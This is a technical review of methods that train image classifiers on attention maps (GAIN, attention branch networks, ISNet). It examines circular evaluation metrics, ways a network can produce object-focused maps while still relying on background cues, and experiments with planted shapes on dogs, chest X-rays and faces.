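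Deletion and insertion were designed to compare several maps of one network, but here the network changed along with its map. A network that has become more confident tends to score higher on insertion even with a poor map. A more informative test would use only the edited-map network and score its own map, a Grad-CAM map and a map of random noise. *EvalAttAI* (2023) uses random noise as a baseline in this way, so a map gets credit only for doing better than the noise.

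The retinal scores are also harder to interpret because more than half of the photographs are of healthy eyes. Removing parts of a healthy eye should not change the network's prediction, however good the map is.

Both scores also depend only on the order of a map's values, as Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. They stretched the values of one map until it looked far more sharply focused, and its scores stayed the same. Neither score can therefore measure how clear a map is, although Mitsuhara and colleagues take their results on the birds to show that their method gives the clearest visual explanation.

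### Pictures unlike any in training

A photograph with grey or black patches cut out is unlike the images the classifier was trained on. If the probability of "boat" drops, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the holes themselves. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background might look like a balloon, so they used a blurred background for insertion to soften such edges. For deletion they kept a constant fill, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

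Gomez and colleagues tested how far masking shifts a ResNet-50's internal features by comparing 100 progressively masked bird photographs with 500 intact ones. With 40 percent of each picture masked, the features were already well away from those of the intact photographs, and they converged on a single point as the pictures went black.

The choice of fill can change which map scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 kinds of map on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the deletion ranking changed with the fill. They also proved that this can happen in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two pixels have values of 4 and 1 and weights of 1 and 2. Replacing them with zero removes 4 and 2 from the score, so the first pixel matters more. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes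 the score in proportion to the weights, so the second matters more. Both rankings are correct, but the first measures how much each pixel contributes to the score, and the second measures how sensitive the score is to changes in each pixel.

Insertion rankings were more stable because the insertion score depends mostly on pictures far from the training data. Picard and colleagues found that 80 percent of the insertion score comes from such pictures, while 80 percent of the deletion score comes from fairly normal ones. They studied ordinary classifiers, but if the same holds for attention branch networks, the edited-map networks have their most consistent advantage on the less trustworthy score. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by counting only shifts towards one plausible alternative class, since damaging a picture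 can shift the prediction to almost any class.

Deletion has another weakness as a test of GAIN, because it does nearly the same thing as the attention mining loss and rewards the same result. A good deletion score after GAIN training could therefore reflect how the loss trained the network to respond to blanked pictures.

### Scoring a map against its own target

Mitsuhara and colleagues also used mean squared error to measure how closely the maps resembled the human ones. On the birds, training with a ResNet-50 reduced the error from 0.550 to 0.205. On the retinal photographs, it fell from 0.129 to 0.090. On any one picture, this error falls exactly when the map-matching loss does, so the researchers were measuring what they had trained the network to reduce.

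The result is still useful because it shows that the network learned to draw human-like maps for test photographs it had not seen, which training did not guarantee. But the measurement uses only the two maps, not the prediction, so it cannot show whether the map is faithful.

Even as a measure of resemblance, the bird figure overstates the improvement. A uniform grey map, with the value 0.5 everywhere, differs from a target between 0 and 1 by at most 0.5 at any point, so its mean squared error is at most 0.25. The original map's error was far above 0.25, and the trained map's was only slightly below it. If the original map was much too bright overall, dimming it would account for a good part of the improvement.

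Evaluation is circular in the same way when researchers train maps on masks and then report how well the maps overlap with masks. This applies to extended GAIN's external supervision loss and most of its successors. (If the maps are meant for segmentation, overlap is the goal and the evaluation isn't circular.) Hundal and colleagues compared networks trained on accurate masks with networks trained on rough regions derived from CLIP. On the pet photographs, a ViT's overlap with the masks was 80.2 percent after training on the masks and 3.2 percent after training on the rough regions, but its accuracy was nearly the same, at 85.5 and 85.9 percent. Training on masks gave better overlap in all 18 combinations of network and dataset, but better accuracy in only nine.

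Besides measuring overlap, Hundal and colleagues removed and restored pixels. The mask-trained networks had a 39 percent smaller area under the removal curve and a 35 percent larger area under the insertion curve. This is better evidence than overlap alone, although the curves being compared again come from different maps and different networks.

Having people rate the maps is still a circular test if people also supplied the training targets. In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (2022), three raters judged whether the maps of differently trained networks were reasonable. The differences in their ratings were highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁴), but the networks' accuracy did not differ significantly.

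### Measures that the loss did not train

Mapping the trained network with a different attribution method gives a partly independent check. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but not in the test. The researchers then measured how much of the square each method's map highlighted. Adding a loss on the Grad-CAM map reduced the figure from 38.7 to 1.5 percent for Grad-CAM, but only from 59.8 to 33.3 percent for LIME, which estimates importance by hiding pieces of the picture.

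Test accuracy rose from 78.9 to 97.4 percent, close to the 98.8 percent of a network trained without squares, so the network had evidently stopped depending on the squares for most digits and had not merely cleaned up its Grad-CAM map. Some of LIME's remaining 33.3 percent may be LIME's own error. Friedrich and colleagues do not report LIME's figure for the network trained without squares, which would have shown whether it was.

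Another method in their comparison, HINT, rewards Grad-CAM brightness on the digit instead of penalizing it on the square. Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent, but the share of the square that Grad-CAM highlighted also rose, from 38.7 to 46.8 percent, so an engineer judging by the map would have rejected the improved network.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared several of these measures. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a coloured patch, a matching background or a tint over the whole picture as a cue. They trained some networks on their own maps, here gradients with respect to the pixels, using losses from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022). For others, they used the masks to change the training pictures, for example by showing the garment alone on a plain background.

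The map losses raised the share of the map that fell on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy with the cues scrambled by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. The map losses also improved other gradient-based maps, but had weaker and less consistent effects on LIME, the related method SHAP, and occlusion, which measures how the class score changes when patches of the picture are covered. Dembinsky and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

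Dembinsky and colleagues also tested faithfulness by deleting pixels, either brightest first or dimmest first, and comparing how long the prediction held. In one setting with a strong patch cue, training with all the losses combined made the network more accurate and less reliant on the patch, and made its maps brighter on the garment, but the faithfulness score fell for the different kinds of map. They suggest that the map had moved further towards the garment than the network's behaviour had. Before that training, the maps could score well by showing the patch that the network was using, so a high score does not mean that the network relies on the right thing. The score can also fall when the network improves, as it did here.

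The most direct check does not use maps. Dembinsky and colleagues showed each network the garment without the cue and the cue without the garment, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A loss on the map cannot improve this difference by changing the map alone. The difference is a less independent test for networks trained on the garment alone, because their training used the same kind of picture, and for them the accuracy with scrambled cues is better evidence. Changing the background of a photograph, as in Li and colleagues' pictures of boats out of water, tests the same thing without leaving part of the image blank. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) goes further and builds new test sets that share only the classification rule with the training data, on the grounds that a network that has learned the rule should be able to apply it there.

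## How a network can satisfy an attention loss without changing what it relies on

In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, the attention map seemed to shift towards the garment more than the network's behaviour did. Attention losses allow this because each one measures something that usually goes along with relying on the object, and a network can change that quantity while still relying on the background.

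### A map that matches the mask

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has two channels and two locations, the object and the background. A single fully connected layer computes the class score from these four values, with a separate weight for each value.

| | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Channel one, activation | 0 | 2 |
| Channel one, weight | −1 | +1 |
| Channel two, activation | 1 | 0 |
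| Channel two, weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up gives a score of 2.5, of which 2 comes from the background. But Grad-CAM uses only one weight per channel, the average of the gradients, and here the gradients are simply the output weights. They average 0 for channel one and 0.5 for channel two, so the map is

$$0\cdot(0,\,2)+0.5\cdot(1,\,0)=(0.5,\,0)$$

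When scaled to a maximum of 1, the map is (1, 0), the same as the object's mask. The external supervision loss is therefore zero and contributes no weight updates, even though 80 percent of the score comes from the background.

Training could plausibly arrive at these weights. Suppose channel one's weight at the object started at +1, so that the unscaled map was (0.5, 2). Lowering either of channel one's weights darkens the background in the map by the same amount. Lowering the background weight also lowers the class score, which increases the classification loss. The object weight multiplies an activation of 0, so it can fall from +1 to −1 without changing the score, and this removes the background from the map.

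This works only if the map loss can train the channel weights, which it can in Schöttl's second-order method but not in *gain.py*. The cue also has to stay in the same place. If water sometimes appeared where the object usually is, channel one would be active there, and its weight of −1 would lower the score for "boat". The method therefore works better for a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray than for water.

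Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified the averaging as the weak step. Whatever the individual gradients are, each channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM map has the same pattern as its feature map, scaled or inverted as a whole. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies the gradient by the activation at each location before adding up the channels:

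$$H^c=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

In the example, this gives (0.5, 2), so the background is four times as bright as the object. The two values add up to 2.5, the class score. Draelos and Carin prove that in any network that ends in one fully connected layer, the HiResCAM values at the last convolutional layer are the terms that the network adds up to get its score, apart from a constant offset. This is not guaranteed for networks with several fully connected layers, such as the VGG that Li and colleagues used for GAIN.

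Draelos and Carin also found that Grad-CAM maps of PASCAL VOC photographs were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM maps from the same network. For one photograph, the Grad-CAM map suggested that the network had recognized a potted plant from the plant alone, but the HiResCAM map showed that it had also used other parts of the picture. When a smooth Grad-CAM map covers a whole object, some of its shape may therefore come from Grad-CAM's averaging.

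### Maps of regions the network cannot see

The averaging can also make a map bright in areas the network doesn't use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, demonstrated this with a network that cannot use the bottom of a picture. They took a variant of VGG whose last feature maps have 14 rows and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. Because convolutional filters overlap, some pixels in the lower half of the picture could still affect the scores through the rows above, but the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, 24 percent of its area, could not. After training on ImageNet, the network had the right answer among its top five guesses for 87.0 percent of pictures, compared with 90.4 percent for the same network without the zeroed weights.

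The test used 200 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. Half were two photographs joined together, and an image generator made the rest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the strength of a map as the square root of the sum of its squared values, and divided the strength in the strip by that of the whole map. HiResCAM scored exactly zero, while Grad-CAM scored 22.7 percent on the joined photographs and 21.6 percent on the generated ones. A completely uniform map would have scored about 49 percent, a little over twice Grad-CAM's scores.

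Taimeskhanov and colleagues also point out a flaw in HiResCAM. Its map was blank over the bottom 61 percent of the picture, although only 24 percent could not affect the network's score. The other blank pixels can affect the score through cells higher up, and HiResCAM assigns their influence to those cells. Its map is therefore correct about the cells of the last layer, but not about the pixels beneath them.

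Their paper includes a theorem about a simpler, untrained network that cannot use the lower half of the picture. If the network has more than 20 filters, its expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the picture is not black, including in the lower half. This happens because, with random weights, a channel's average is as likely to be positive as negative, and the ReLU keeps only the positive results. The theorem is weak evidence about trained networks, so the experiment is the stronger evidence. The network in the experiment had not been trained on its maps, so the mismatch between Grad-CAM and the score exists before any attention loss is applied.

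### What a pooled ending leaves open

Many newer networks, including ResNet and DenseNet, end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Each channel of the last convolutional layer then has the same gradient at every location, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map at that layer, up to a constant factor. The two-location example is impossible in such a network because channel one could not have a weight of −1 at the object and +1 at the background.

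The background can affect the answer without appearing in the map, because the ReLU removes negative evidence. Suppose, ignoring the constant factor from pooling, that every picture starts with a "boat" score of 2, the hull adds 0.5, and a channel that detects dry land subtracts 2. A boat on water scores 2.5 and a boat on land scores 0.5, the same as if the network had started at 0 and added 2 for water. If we list the hull's value first and the background's second, the map for the boat on land is (0.5, −2) before the ReLU and (0.5, 0) after it. The map for the boat on water is (0.5, 0) before and after, so both final maps match the mask.

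Keeping the negative values would reveal the land in the first picture. It would not help with the second, which is the usual kind of training picture, because the evidence there is the absence of land. The offset that stands in for the water isn't tied to any location, so no map can show it.

The background can also lower the scores of other classes. In a network that assigns each image to a single class, the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose the hull contributes 0.5 to "boat" and 1 to "car".

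| | "Boat" score | "Car" score | Is water bright in the "boat" map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water raises "boat" by 2 | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Water lowers "car" by 2 | 0.5 | −1 | No |

"Boat" scores 1.5 higher than "car" in both rows, so the probabilities and the classification loss are identical. Without the water, "car" scores higher in both. A loss on the true class's map penalizes only the first row, so training favours the second. HiResCAM would not help, because the water contributes nothing to the "boat" score in the second row. The network could not satisfy the loss this way in GAIN's original experiments on PASCAL VOC, because each class was a separate yes-or-no question and lowering the "car" score could not make "boat" more probable.

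Bassi and colleagues describe both problems in the appendix of the paper that introduced the ISNet. Their example is a triangle that appears on X-rays of COVID-19 patients and lowers the scores of the other diagnoses. They tried to fix extended GAIN by replacing the ReLU with the absolute value and by applying the external supervision loss to the maps of all classes. Neither change improved results on images from other sources, and the network still used the background. They concluded that Grad-CAM has a more fundamental weakness.

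### Background information in object cells

Grad-CAM stretches the last feature maps over the picture as though each cell described the pixels beneath it. This seems roughly true in ordinarily trained networks, but the architecture does not require it. Each cell can respond to a much larger region, called its receptive field. Bassi and colleagues cite a receptive field 212 pixels wide for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, nearly the full width of a 224-pixel picture, and over 1,000 pixels for deeper networks such as ResNet-101. Activity in the corner of an early layer can therefore cause activity in the middle of a late one.

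In the two-location example, earlier layers could move channel one's activity from the background to the object, so that its activations are (2, 0) instead of (0, 2). If the channel has a weight of 1 at both locations, as a pooled ending requires, the score is still 2.5. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM now both produce the map (2.5, 0), which matches the mask after scaling. But painting over the water in the photograph still lowers the score to 0.5.

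Bassi and colleagues call this spurious mapping, and an ordinary circuit can produce it. For example, a network could recognize boats using a feature that responds to a hull with water under it, instead of a feature for the hull alone. Both features are active at the hull, so the map would be bright there in either case.

They also explain why training might lead to such a solution. A network that doesn't use the background satisfies the map loss but loses a cue that helps it classify the training pictures. With spurious mapping, a network satisfies the map loss and keeps the cue, so the sum of the two losses can be lower.

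Their evidence is that the Grad-CAM maps of their GAIN networks showed little or no background, while heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation showed plenty. Tests that removed or switched the background cue supported the layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps. Raising the weight of the external supervision loss as far as 10,000, a thousand times Li and colleagues' value, did not solve the problem. This would be expected if the loss was already close to zero, since multiplying a tiny number by a thousand still leaves little to correct.

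For two of their three tasks with planted cues, Bassi and colleagues used a DenseNet and took the map from just before its global average pooling. Averaged gradients therefore cannot explain the misleading maps in those tasks, and the receptive field is a more likely cause. However, Bassi and colleagues did not trace a signal from a particular background pixel to a particular object cell, so the mechanism remains an inference from the maps and the failed repairs.

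Taking the map from an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller, would restrict this route. But Bassi and colleagues argue that the network would then have to distinguish the object from its background using only the few layers up to that point.

### Is relevance propagation immune?

The ISNet avoids Grad-CAM and penalizes background in heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from a class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

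$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

$R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, $a_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them, and $z_k$ is the total input to unit $k$, including its offset. The constant $\varepsilon$, which Bassi and colleagues set to 0.01, prevents division by very small numbers. If earlier layers have moved information about the water into the hull's cell, the calculation traces it back to the water. A penalty on background relevance then applies to the network's use of the water, unlike a penalty on the Grad-CAM map.

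In *Faster ISNet*, Bassi and colleagues say that training on these heatmaps is "immune" to spurious mapping. Their argument is sound for information moved between locations, but it would be too strong as a general guarantee against hidden reliance on the background, and their own papers describe exceptions. A heatmap for only the winning class is not enough, and a single heatmap for all classes together can also miss reliance on the background, because positive relevance from one class may cancel negative relevance from another. In preliminary experiments, two other rules for dividing the relevance did not make the network at all resistant to background cues.

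Cancellation is also possible within a single class. Suppose the lower layers have collected the amount of water in a picture into one unit with the value $x=2$. Two units above it compute

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=2,\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)=1$$

and the network adds $h_1-h_2=1$ to the score for "boat". Without water, $x$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are all 0, so the water is worth exactly 1.

Relevance propagation gives $h_1$ a relevance of 2 and $h_2$ a relevance of −1. The first unit passes its 2 back to $x$. The second unit's input is 1, made up of 2 from $x$ and −1 from the offset, so it passes $(2/1)\times(-1)=-2$ to $x$ and +1 to the offset. The total for $x$ is $2-2=0$, or about 0.01 with $\varepsilon=0.01$, and propagating further down cannot recover the cancelled relevance. The heatmap therefore shows almost no relevance on the water, although removing the water would lower the score by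 1.

This happens because any amount of water above 1 has the same effect as 1, so small changes around 2 make no difference. A marker that is either fully present or absent would fit this pattern well. The example shows that immunity is not mathematically guaranteed, but it does not show that training finds such a solution. In Bassi and colleagues' tests, the ISNet's performance held up when they removed the planted cues.

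Some heatmap losses can also fall because the whole map becomes fainter. RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalizes the gradients of the prediction with respect to background pixels. Bassi and colleagues found that this loss fell without a matching drop in the network's reliance on the background. When they raised the loss's weight enough to remove that reliance, the network was practically guessing. To prevent a fainter map from lowering the loss, the ISNet's loss divides the background relevance by the average relevance of the object, and a second term keeps the object's total relevance within a fixed range. GAIN's external supervision loss is partly protected because a uniformly faint map is far from the target of 1 on the object.

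### Recognizing masked pictures

GAIN uses the same network to score the intact and the masked image, so the network can lower the attention mining loss by learning to recognize masked images.

A masked picture contains a dark area with soft edges, which few ordinary photographs have. A convolutional network could learn a feature that detects this area and give it a weight of −5 for every class. In the boat example of the guided attention inference network, this feature, when fully active, would lower the masked picture's score from 1.2 to −3.8 and the total loss from 1.5 to −3.5. The feature is inactive on intact photographs, so the classification loss and the attention maps would not change. With raw scores, a more negative weight would lower the loss even further. The sigmoid in *gain.py* limits this reduction but does not eliminate it.

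The 98 percent fall in total loss that Li and colleagues report could therefore come from better maps or from a network that detects masks. Moving each mask to a random position in the picture could distinguish these explanations. If the score fell about as much as before, the network would be responding to the mask rather than to the object's removal.

Stammes, Runia and colleagues (2020) make a related criticism in *Find it if You Can*. They argue that sharing weights between intact and erased pictures may harm performance because the two kinds of picture have different distributions, though they do not say that the network might learn to detect the erasure. Their method uses a second network for the masked pictures. It learns to name the class despite the erasure, while the first network learns to draw masks that make this difficult. A feature that lowered every score on masked pictures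 would make the second network worse at its task, so training discourages it.

The second network may, however, get information from the shape of the mask. If the mask follows a dog's outline, it leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a network trained on many such holes could learn to identify the class from their shape. The mining loss would then stay high even after the whole dog had been erased, which would push the first network to erase more than the dog.

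Stammes and colleagues do address the opposite extreme, in which the first network erases the entire picture. They call this a trivial solution and add a penalty on the map's average brightness to prevent it, whereas Li and colleagues relied on the classification loss. Stammes and colleagues also observe that maps trained by erasing often spread to background regions highly correlated with the object. Their penalty encourages smaller maps, but it applies equally to these regions and to the object.

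The mining loss can also become low before the map covers the whole object. *FickleNet* (2019) points out that a classifier responds mainly to the strongest features, so erasing only an object's most distinctive parts may be enough to confuse it. Erasing a dog's head, for example, may lower the score so much that further training does little to extend the map over the body. A low mining loss is consistent with a map of the head, the whole dog or the whole picture. The right amount of erasing probably differs between pictures, and *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing* (2017), which introduced the method behind AE-PSL, left adapting the erasing steps to each image for future work.

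### When the map contains the answer

An attention branch network uses its attention map to compute its answer, but the map can still be misleading about where the evidence came from. The attention branch learns to predict the class from the whole picture, and it can pass its prediction to the perception branch through the pattern of the map.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this behaviour in a related family of methods that train two networks together. A selector network sees the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor network classifies from those features alone. With one of these methods, L2X, the selector could choose only one pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, yet the predictor named the digit correctly 96.0 percent of the time. One pixel contains very little information about which digit a picture shows.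 The selector had recognized the digit itself and used the pixel's position to encode it.

Jethani and colleagues study methods that hide the unselected features and penalize the number selected. They prove that the best solution can be a code, in which the choice of features conveys the label. If the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the optimal selector never chooses more than one feature, because encoding the label this way incurs a smaller penalty than showing the real evidence.

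The gate of an attention branch network can also encode the class. Suppose a feature has the value 1 at both of two locations in every picture, so it carries no information about the class. The attention branch produces the map (0.9, 0.1) when it recognizes a boat and (0.1, 0.9) when it recognizes a car. After the default gate, $1+M$, the feature becomes (1.9, 1.1) for boats and (1.1, 1.9) for cars. The perception branch can then identify the class by subtracting the second value from the first, which gives +0.8 for boats and −0.8 for cars. The plain gate, $M$, gives the same differences.

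Such a map can look sensible. The attention branch might recognize boats from the water and then brighten the hull in the map. A person looking at the map would conclude that the network had used the hull, but the perception branch might only be responding to the hull-shaped pattern in the map. Training on edited maps does not rule this out, since it teaches the attention branch to produce a characteristic shape for each class.

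Jethani and colleagues also prove that the best solution omits features that only determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to a patient's risk of dying, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose between the scan and the X-ray, then leave troponin out of its selection, because the choice already gives the predictor that information. Water could play the same part in an attention branch network if it determined which region the map highlights without being highlighted itself.

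These proofs do not apply directly to attention branch networks. The usual design has no penalty on bright areas, and the default gate hides nothing, so the perception branch can use the real evidence without increasing the loss. The incentive to use a code is therefore weaker, though it is probably stronger in Iida and colleagues' version, which blocks every cell below a threshold. Hirano and colleagues observed that maps can shrink to a few pixels, which would also be consistent with a code, but a tiny map could have other causes.

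To check for a code, Jethani and colleagues train an evaluator on randomly chosen subsets of each input. Training a new classifier on the selected pixels is not enough, because it can learn the code too. The random choices of features carry no information about the label, so the evaluator learns only what the visible features reveal. If it cannot classify from the selector's choices, the selector was probably conveying the label through a code.

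A network can also satisfy the map-matching loss in a simpler unintended way, by using different information for the map and the classification. Bassi and colleagues trained a network with one branch for outlining the lungs and another for diagnosis. The outlines were about equally good with and without planted shapes in the training and test pictures (intersection over union of 0.886 and 0.893), but the diagnoses depended heavily on the shapes. The branches shared their early layers but used different information from them. Likewise, an attention branch can learn to draw good masks while the perception branch uses the background.

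### Possible and likely

These constructions show that a network can produce a good map and still rely on the background, but they don't show how often training leads to this combination. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered Grad-CAM maps at will with essentially no change in accuracy, but they note that Grad-CAM has proved useful for normally trained networks. Their manipulation was deliberate, whereas ordinary training is not designed to produce misleading maps. Bassi and colleagues likewise report that spurious mapping does not seem common in networks trained only to classify.

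An attention loss trains the network to remove the background from its attention map, but the network may still use the background to classify. This is more likely when a background cue greatly reduces the classification loss. If the object alone is enough to classify nearly every training picture, ignoring the cue barely raises that loss, and relying on the object may be the easiest solution to reach. If the cue is much easier to learn than the object, as a bright marker is compared with a faint shadow on a lung, a network that ignores the cue will have a clearly higher classification loss for much of its training.

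In experiments, an attention loss has sometimes changed what the network relies on and sometimes changed only the map. In Friedrich and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, a loss on the Grad-CAM map stopped the network from depending on the grey squares for most digits. In *Faster ISNet*, extended GAIN resisted planted numbers in photographs of 120 dog breeds but produced misleading maps on COVID-19 X-rays. The two tasks used different networks and different images, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the dataset, task, starting weights and training settings all affect the result of training on Grad-CAM maps, which they describe as unpredictable.

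## Experiments with planted background cues and images from other hospitals

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on the background is to change the background and see whether the prediction changes. Li and colleagues ran two such tests, and GAIN did well in both. Bassi and colleagues later ran harder tests while developing a rival method, the ISNet, and in some of them extended GAIN did no better than ordinary training.

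### Boats on land and empty water

The table shows how often each network predicted "boat" for Li and colleagues' 50 images of boats without water (first column, higher is better) and 50 images of water without boats (second column, lower is better).

| Training | "Boat" for boats without water | "Boat" for water without boats | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 70% | 36% |
| GAIN | 48% | 38% | 55% |
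| Extended GAIN, 9 boat masks | 64% | 32% | 66% |
| Extended GAIN, 78 boat masks | 84% | 16% | 84% |

The ordinary network classified images of empty water as "boat" more often than images of boats on land, so its overall accuracy was below 50%.

GAIN without masks did clearly better than the ordinary network on empty water, but not on boats on land. It recognized 24 of the 50 boats on land, compared with 21 for the ordinary network. Even if GAIN recognized the same 21 boats and three more, a paired significance test would give p = 0.25, so the difference could easily be chance. On empty water, GAIN was right 31 times and the ordinary network 15 times. That gap is about 3.4 standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of pictures.

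GAIN's accuracy on the benchmark's own validation images also rose, from 83 to 90 percent. If it had done better on empty water just by predicting "boat" less often, it would have missed more boats elsewhere, and it did not. If GAIN had learned to look for the boat and the water together, as Li and colleagues suggest, it would no longer predict "boat" from water alone, but it would still have trouble recognizing a boat on a trailer.

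The masks made the larger difference. With 78 boat masks, the network recognized 42 of the 50 boats on land, 18 more than GAIN without masks, and correctly classified 42 of the 50 pictures of water. With nine masks, it recognized eight more boats and correctly classified three more pictures of water than GAIN without masks. This result is less certain because the difference in boats is only about 1.6 standard errors, but accuracy rose steadily with the number of masks, which makes a real effect more likely.

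The method may also have needed more labelling than the nine boat masks. Li and colleagues took these networks from their segmentation experiments, which used sets of 200 to 1,464 masks across all classes. The nine boat masks were therefore probably part of the set of 200, and the masks for other objects may have helped the network separate objects from backgrounds in general.

The boat experiment is the best evidence in the original paper that training on the map can change what a network relies on, because the test scores only the network's answers. But Li and colleagues did not compare the attention loss with another use of the same masks, such as cutting the 78 boats out of their photographs and pasting them onto fields and car parks. The test shows that giving the network the boats' locations helped, but an attention loss may not be the best way to do that.

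### A camera from a new viewpoint

In the second test, the network had to identify which of two ways an industrial camera was facing. The camera is highly symmetrical, and only gaps and small markers on its surface distinguish the two orientations. Li and colleagues trained on 700 pictures, 350 for each orientation. For extended GAIN, they also drew boxes around the gaps and markers in 40 of the pictures.

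On 100 new pictures with a similar viewpoint and background, the ordinary network was right almost every time. On another 100, taken from different viewpoints against different backgrounds, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Extended GAIN classified every picture in both sets correctly.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the test does not isolate the effect of the background. The second set also changed the viewpoint, so the ordinary network may have failed because it had never seen the camera from those angles. The boxes also provided more information than a mask of the whole camera would have, because they marked the details that determine the correct label. This is a realistic way to use GAIN in a factory, where an engineer knows which marker matters. The result is weaker evidence for photographs or X-rays, where a person can outline the animal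 or the lungs but may not know which features inside the outline matter.

### Shapes planted in the corner

Bassi and colleagues planted the background cue themselves, so they knew what it was and could remove it. They added a white triangle, circle or square, depending on the label, near the edge of every training picture. In the chest X-rays, for example, COVID-19 images had a triangle, pneumonia images a circle and images of healthy lungs a square. Each shape was a tenth of the picture's height and width.

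The experiments planted shapes in three image collections: 501 photographs of three dog breeds, only 240 of them for training; 13,932 chest X-rays; and 30,000 photographs of faces, labelled for rosy cheeks, high cheekbones and smiling. The researchers then tested each network with the shapes in place, with the shapes removed, and with the shapes swapped so that they pointed to a wrong answer.

Each cell of the table gives three macro F1 scores, measured with the shapes in place, removed and swapped. The F1 score for one class is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the network's answers for that class that are right, and recall, the share of that class's pictures that the network identifies correctly. It is high only if both are high. The macro score averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight.

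| Network | Dogs | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.926 / 0.419 / 0.071 | 0.775 / 0.434 / 0.195 | 0.974 / 0.641 / 0.398 |
| Extended GAIN | 0.935 / 0.445 / 0.100 | 0.410 / 0.306 / 0.219 | 0.886 / 0.773 / 0.633 |
| RRR | 0.851 / 0.548 / 0.299 | 0.464 / 0.458 / 0.426 | 0.794 / 0.770 / 0.557 |
| Segment, then classify | 0.519 / 0.519 / 0.518 | 0.618 / 0.619 / 0.618 | 0.794 / 0.794 / 0.794 |
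| ISNet | 0.548 / 0.553 / 0.548 | 0.775 / 0.775 / 0.775 | 0.807 / 0.807 / 0.807 |
| Ordinary, trained without shapes | – / 0.556 / – | – / 0.546 / – | – / 0.802 / – |

RRR penalizes the gradients of background pixels, and the ISNet penalizes background relevance in heatmaps. The "segment, then classify" system uses two networks. The first outlines the dog, lungs or face, and the second classifies the picture with everything outside that outline erased. If the outline is good, the shapes planted in the background never reach the second network.

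On the dogs, extended GAIN behaved almost exactly like the ordinary network. The ordinary network classified 192 of the 201 test photographs correctly with the shapes in place and only 10 after the swap. After the swap, GAIN scored 0.100 and the ordinary network 0.071, and the difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in either figure. Because of spurious mapping, GAIN's Grad-CAM maps showed no attention to the shapes.

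For the dog experiment, Bassi and colleagues give the ordinary network's score without shapes as 0.419 in their table but 0.546 in their text. The lower figure fits their report that the network classified 89 of the 201 photographs (44 percent) correctly in this test. If the higher figure were right, GAIN would have done worse than ordinary training when the shapes were removed.

Without the shapes, GAIN scored 0.306 on the X-rays, about the same as random guessing among the three diagnoses, which would score about 0.31 on this test set. A network that has learned little about lungs can't score much lower when the shapes are removed, so it isn't a sign of success that GAIN's three scores are closer together than the ordinary network's. GAIN also scored far below the ordinary network with the shapes in place, so its training had evidently gone wrong in some way beyond a reliance on the background.

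GAIN clearly helped on the faces. With swapped shapes, it scored 0.633, compared with 0.398 for ordinary training, and the uncertainty in each figure is only about 0.02 to 0.03. Between the first test and the last, the ordinary network's score fell by 0.576 and GAIN's fell by 0.253, so training on the map removed more than half of the drop. The scores of the ISNet and the two-network system did not fall.

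One possible reason is that each facial attribute is a separate yes-or-no question, so a shape cannot help by lowering the scores of competing classes. However, preventing shapes from helping in this way did not improve GAIN's results on images from other sources. Another possible reason is that the face network had 24,183 training photographs and the dog network had 240, and it is much easier to learn what a smile looks like from the larger set.

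The ISNet's results are good evidence that penalizing a heatmap can stop a network from using the background. With the shapes removed, it scored about the same on dogs and faces as an ordinary network trained without them. On X-rays it scored much higher, 0.775 compared with 0.546, probably because the original X-rays already contained background cues from the hospitals they came from. The two-network system also resisted the shapes, but with the same classifier, the ISNet runs about 70 to 108 percent faster and has almost 80 percent fewer parameters because it needs no separate network to draw the outline.

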